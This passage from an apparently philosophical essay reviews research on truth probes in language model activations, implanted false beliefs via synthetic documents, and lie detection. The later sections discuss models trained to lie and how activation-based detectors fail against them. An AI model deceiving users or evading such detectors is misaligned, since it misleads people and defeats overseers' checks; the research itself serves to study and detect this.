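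Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, so the choice of layer does not explain their failure. Bao and colleagues' explanation remains plausible, though, because the model was older. Comparisons cause a similar difficulty. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes on sentences saying that one number is larger than another. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that on sentences with "smaller" instead, these probes were 7% accurate for a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% accurate for one with 70 billion. The first probe was nearly always wrong, as if it had learned to check whether the bigger number comes first. When Marks and Tegmark trained on both kinds of comparison, the probes recognised correct translations from Spanish with 97% accuracy in both models. That is hard to explain unless numbers and translations share some representation related to truth.

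### Why look inside, and what to look for

Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal state that represents it as true and guides what one does. On this view, a probe could find the belief itself, while behaviour is only evidence of it. Interpretationists attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour alone.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue for looking inside language models because of the evidence available there, without claiming that every kind of believer needs such a state. Economists can elicit people's credences by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money, and the offer may not motivate it. We can, however, record everything inside the model, change any part of it and run it again. We could also use an internal state to detect a lie without relying on what the liar says.

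Their pessimism about behaviour is out of date. They wrote that language models do no long-term planning and merely output token probabilities. But models now work as agents, and Smolin and Wilder found that strong models' bets and decisions fit a single credence. The argument about lying still holds, because a careful liar can make its actions fit its story.

Herrmann and Levinstein also argue that a model might well have such a state. An investor who cares only about profit still needs true beliefs about companies. Similarly, a system trained only to predict text could benefit from tracking what is true. Whether it does is an empirical question. They propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like, and a state can satisfy each one to a greater or lesser degree.

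| Criterion | What it requires | Counterpart in the logic of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | None, since beliefs may be false |
| Coherence | Readings agree across paraphrases and fit together under "not", "and" and "or" | Consistency and parts of closure |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works for every subject | One operator B for all sentences |
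| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to output | None, though a liar must act on the belief |

They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to identify a belief. Azaria and Mitchell selected their probes for accuracy, but the probes failed on negated statements. Burns and colleagues selected theirs for a kind of coherence that many irrelevant properties also have.

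An experimenter can test whether a model uses a representation by changing the activations and observing what the model does. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain. If we push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should recommend something else, such as holding a newspaper overhead. The test is harder with a deceptive model, because a dishonest adviser uses true beliefs to give different advice from an honest one.

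Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria using probes on whole layers and on single attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention mechanism. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, and training on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs, at least if a belief is any state that plays the right role. But coherence has the weakest evidence, and it matters most for logical omniscience, because a state can be accurate, uniform and useful without behaving like B.

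### Readings in context

Most of these tests use standalone sentences, but a chatbot's sentences come after other text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how a probe's reading for one sentence changes when another precedes it. In one example, the premise is that four children are playing in some water and the conclusion is that the children are wet.

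Relevant premises had large effects on the readings. In Llama2-7b, one probe's average reading for school science answers was 0.50 without premises, 0.92 after premises that supported the answer and 0.10 after premises that contradicted it. The readings moved as they would if the model had drawn the conclusion from the premises. Marta's case has the same form, with the day and the closing rule as premises.

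Irrelevant text also shifted the probes' readings. For probes trained on sentences without premises, an unrelated premise or even a string of random characters often shifted the reading about as much as the relevant premise did. Training with premises reduced this effect but did not remove it, so part of any change in a reading may come from having more text, regardless of its content.

Schouten and colleagues then changed the activations instead of the text, pushing Llama2-13b's representation of a premise towards falsehood. Readings for conclusions that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, and readings for conclusions that it contradicted rose. The model thus seems to use a premise's position along this direction when it evaluates conclusions, which resembles a weak, graded form of axiom K.

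Context can also make lies harder to detect. When the context denies a premise, a model can either accept the denial or rely on its own belief about the premise. In the later layers of one pair of models, the version trained to follow instructions tended more than the other to accept what the context asserted. If a chatbot lies that a product is in stock, that statement becomes part of the context, and the lie might lead the model to represent the claim as true by the time a probe is applied.

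### Implanted facts

Accuracy tests use sentences that a model should get right, but the definition of lying also applies to speakers with false beliefs, such as Pablo. To check a probe on false beliefs, one needs a model whose false beliefs are known. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to create such models by implanting 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods:

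- a persuasive system prompt
- direct edits to the weights that store a fact
- further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that take the claim for granted

They then tested whether the model drew consequences from the claim by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's budget for oven maintenance. Prompted models and models trained on documents usually gave answers that fitted the false claim, except for the most absurd claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Direct edits often implanted only one aspect of a claim, like a sentence added to a belief base whose owner draws no conclusions from it.

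These results are evidence that an implanted belief can spread, but not that the model's beliefs are closed under logical consequence. The training documents included background and likely implications as well as the claim, so the model may have read some of the consequences instead of inferring them. The scores also exclude ambiguous answers, which may be cases where a model missed a consequence.

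The methods differed most when the models' beliefs were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they might have learned something false, or had another model argue against the claim. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while those trained on documents mostly defended it. Giving a document-trained model more time to reason made little difference. Belief in absurd claims was easily weakened, and sometimes a model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. In Elga and Rayo's terms, the two tasks would need different rows in the model's access table.

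For most claims, an ordinary truth probe classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false after both prompting and training. By this measure, the prompted models believed claims that they dropped when challenged. Slocum and colleagues conclude that these models had never really believed the claims, whereas someone who equates belief with the probe's reading would say that the challenge changed the models' beliefs.

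They also tried a stricter probe, using 20 false and 20 true facts that they implanted in a smaller model and 20 facts that they did not implant. They trained probes to separate true from false on all but one of these 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's original training. They found no single direction that separated these from facts the model had learned in the ordinary way.

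When a probe does separate implanted claims from ordinary facts, the result is harder to interpret. The stricter probe responded partly to whether a statement seemed normal, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than usual. Slocum and colleagues therefore warn that a model may represent an implanted claim differently from ordinary facts and still believe it.

### Truth, likelihood and common opinion

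The same difficulty affects every truth probe. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could detect instead of truth, including "commonly believed", "easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community". To label training sentences, we need claims whose truth is beyond dispute, and these tend to have all the other properties too. An alternative such as "true and contains no negation" is easy to rule out. To rule out "commonly believed", we would need sentences on which common opinion is wrong, but we would mislabel any sentence that everyone, including us, is wrong about.

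Suppose someone had trained a probe in 1700, when 2^67 − 1 was on Mersenne's list of primes. The statement "2^67 − 1 is prime" would have been labeled true, although the number is composite, so a probe for common opinion would have scored better on it than a probe for truth. This is Friedl and colleagues' problem of the evaluation simulator, with the probe in place of the chatbot.

Testing whether a model uses what a probe reads does not remove the difficulty. A model trained on human text may base its output on an estimate of what people think, and changing that estimate would change its answers. Cases where the rival explanations predict different results are more informative. When wrong answers in the context made UnifiedQA's output worse, Burns and colleagues' probe stayed accurate, which is evidence against the idea that it tracked only the likely continuation. The experiment with Alice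 points the other way. Results with personas are also discouraging. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many existing probes fail when a model plays someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist.

Some systems may not distinguish between what is true and what people think. If a model has one estimate that guides everything it does, and this estimate follows common opinion, then the model shares the common opinion. The objection matters when a model represents the two separately, because a lie about an unpopular truth depends on the difference between them.

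### From a reading to a belief operator

Suppose that a probe did respond to what a model takes to be true. One could then try to define explicit belief in a context c:

E_c φ is true if and only if p_c(φ) ≥ t

Here p_c(φ) is the probe's reading at the end of φ when φ follows the context c, and t is a threshold. This gives an operator only if we also specify a language by saying which texts express claims, because a probe returns a number for any text, including a question, a line of verse or half a sentence. The claim a text expresses can also depend on the context. For example, "It is in stock" is about a different product in each conversation.

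A probe's reading is not the model's credence, so the threshold t means less than it seems to. Multiplying every weight in w by 10 leaves the truth direction and the ranking of sentences unchanged, but raises a reading of 0.60 to 0.98. If t is 0.9, the model would then count as having a new belief, although nothing in the model had changed. Calibrating the probe so that 80% of the sentences with a reading of 0.8 are true does not make the reading a credence, because an overconfident model could be certain of all of them.

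The definition does not guarantee any of the axioms. D in its stronger form requires that a sentence and its negation never both reach t. Closure under entailment requires that a conclusion never have a lower reading than a sentence that entails it. If the readings obeyed all the laws of probability and t were above 0.5, both conditions would hold, but the model, like any threshold believer, would still fail to believe some conjunctions of its beliefs. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple sentences also rank true conjunctions above false ones, but do less well with "or" on several topics. Like their negation test, this tests only how the probes rank sentences, not how the reading for "φ and ψ" relates to the readings for φ and ψ.

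Probe readings do seem to reflect a model's failure to draw some consequences of its beliefs. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, probes could separate true from false sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", but true and false sums with two or three operations became increasingly mixed. Separation declined similarly when the model had to count the German cities in a list of more than two cities. Because a model has a fixed number of layers, we would expect its explicit beliefs to stop at about this level of complexity.

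The limit could also lie in the probe. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares two probes on multiple-choice questions given to DeepSeek-R1. A linear probe was right 31.85% of the time. A probe that could weigh information from many tokens was right 87.98% of the time, but only 28.24% when trained on random labels, so it was probably not answering the questions itself. A low score from a simple probe therefore does not show that the information is missing from the activations.

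Even a perfect probe would read the model's response to a presented sentence, rather than search a stored list. Of the senses of "explicit", this is closest to an answer produced on request. If we present "the museum is closed" to a model in Marta's position, the sentence may prompt the inference that she failed to make. A sentence that a model merely reads can also require a different probe from one that it has to judge. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those for the same sentences alone. With the question added, probes trained on arithmetic carried over better to facts about cities.

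To test for lying, one can read the activations while the chatbot writes its own sentence, instead of presenting it with an extra one. Suppose it writes "It is in stock" and the reading for that sentence is low. This may be the best evidence so far that it believes ¬σ as it speaks. But a low reading may also mean that it has no opinion, in which case the statement is bullshit. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad that uses more than two classes instead of a single scale from false to true. The definition of lying requires at least three classes.

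Researchers have begun to test probes on models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 such models and verified their hidden beliefs from their written reasoning and their behaviour on other tasks. When a prompt told the model to lie, probes and other detectors had worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Another model that read the written reasoning identified lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.
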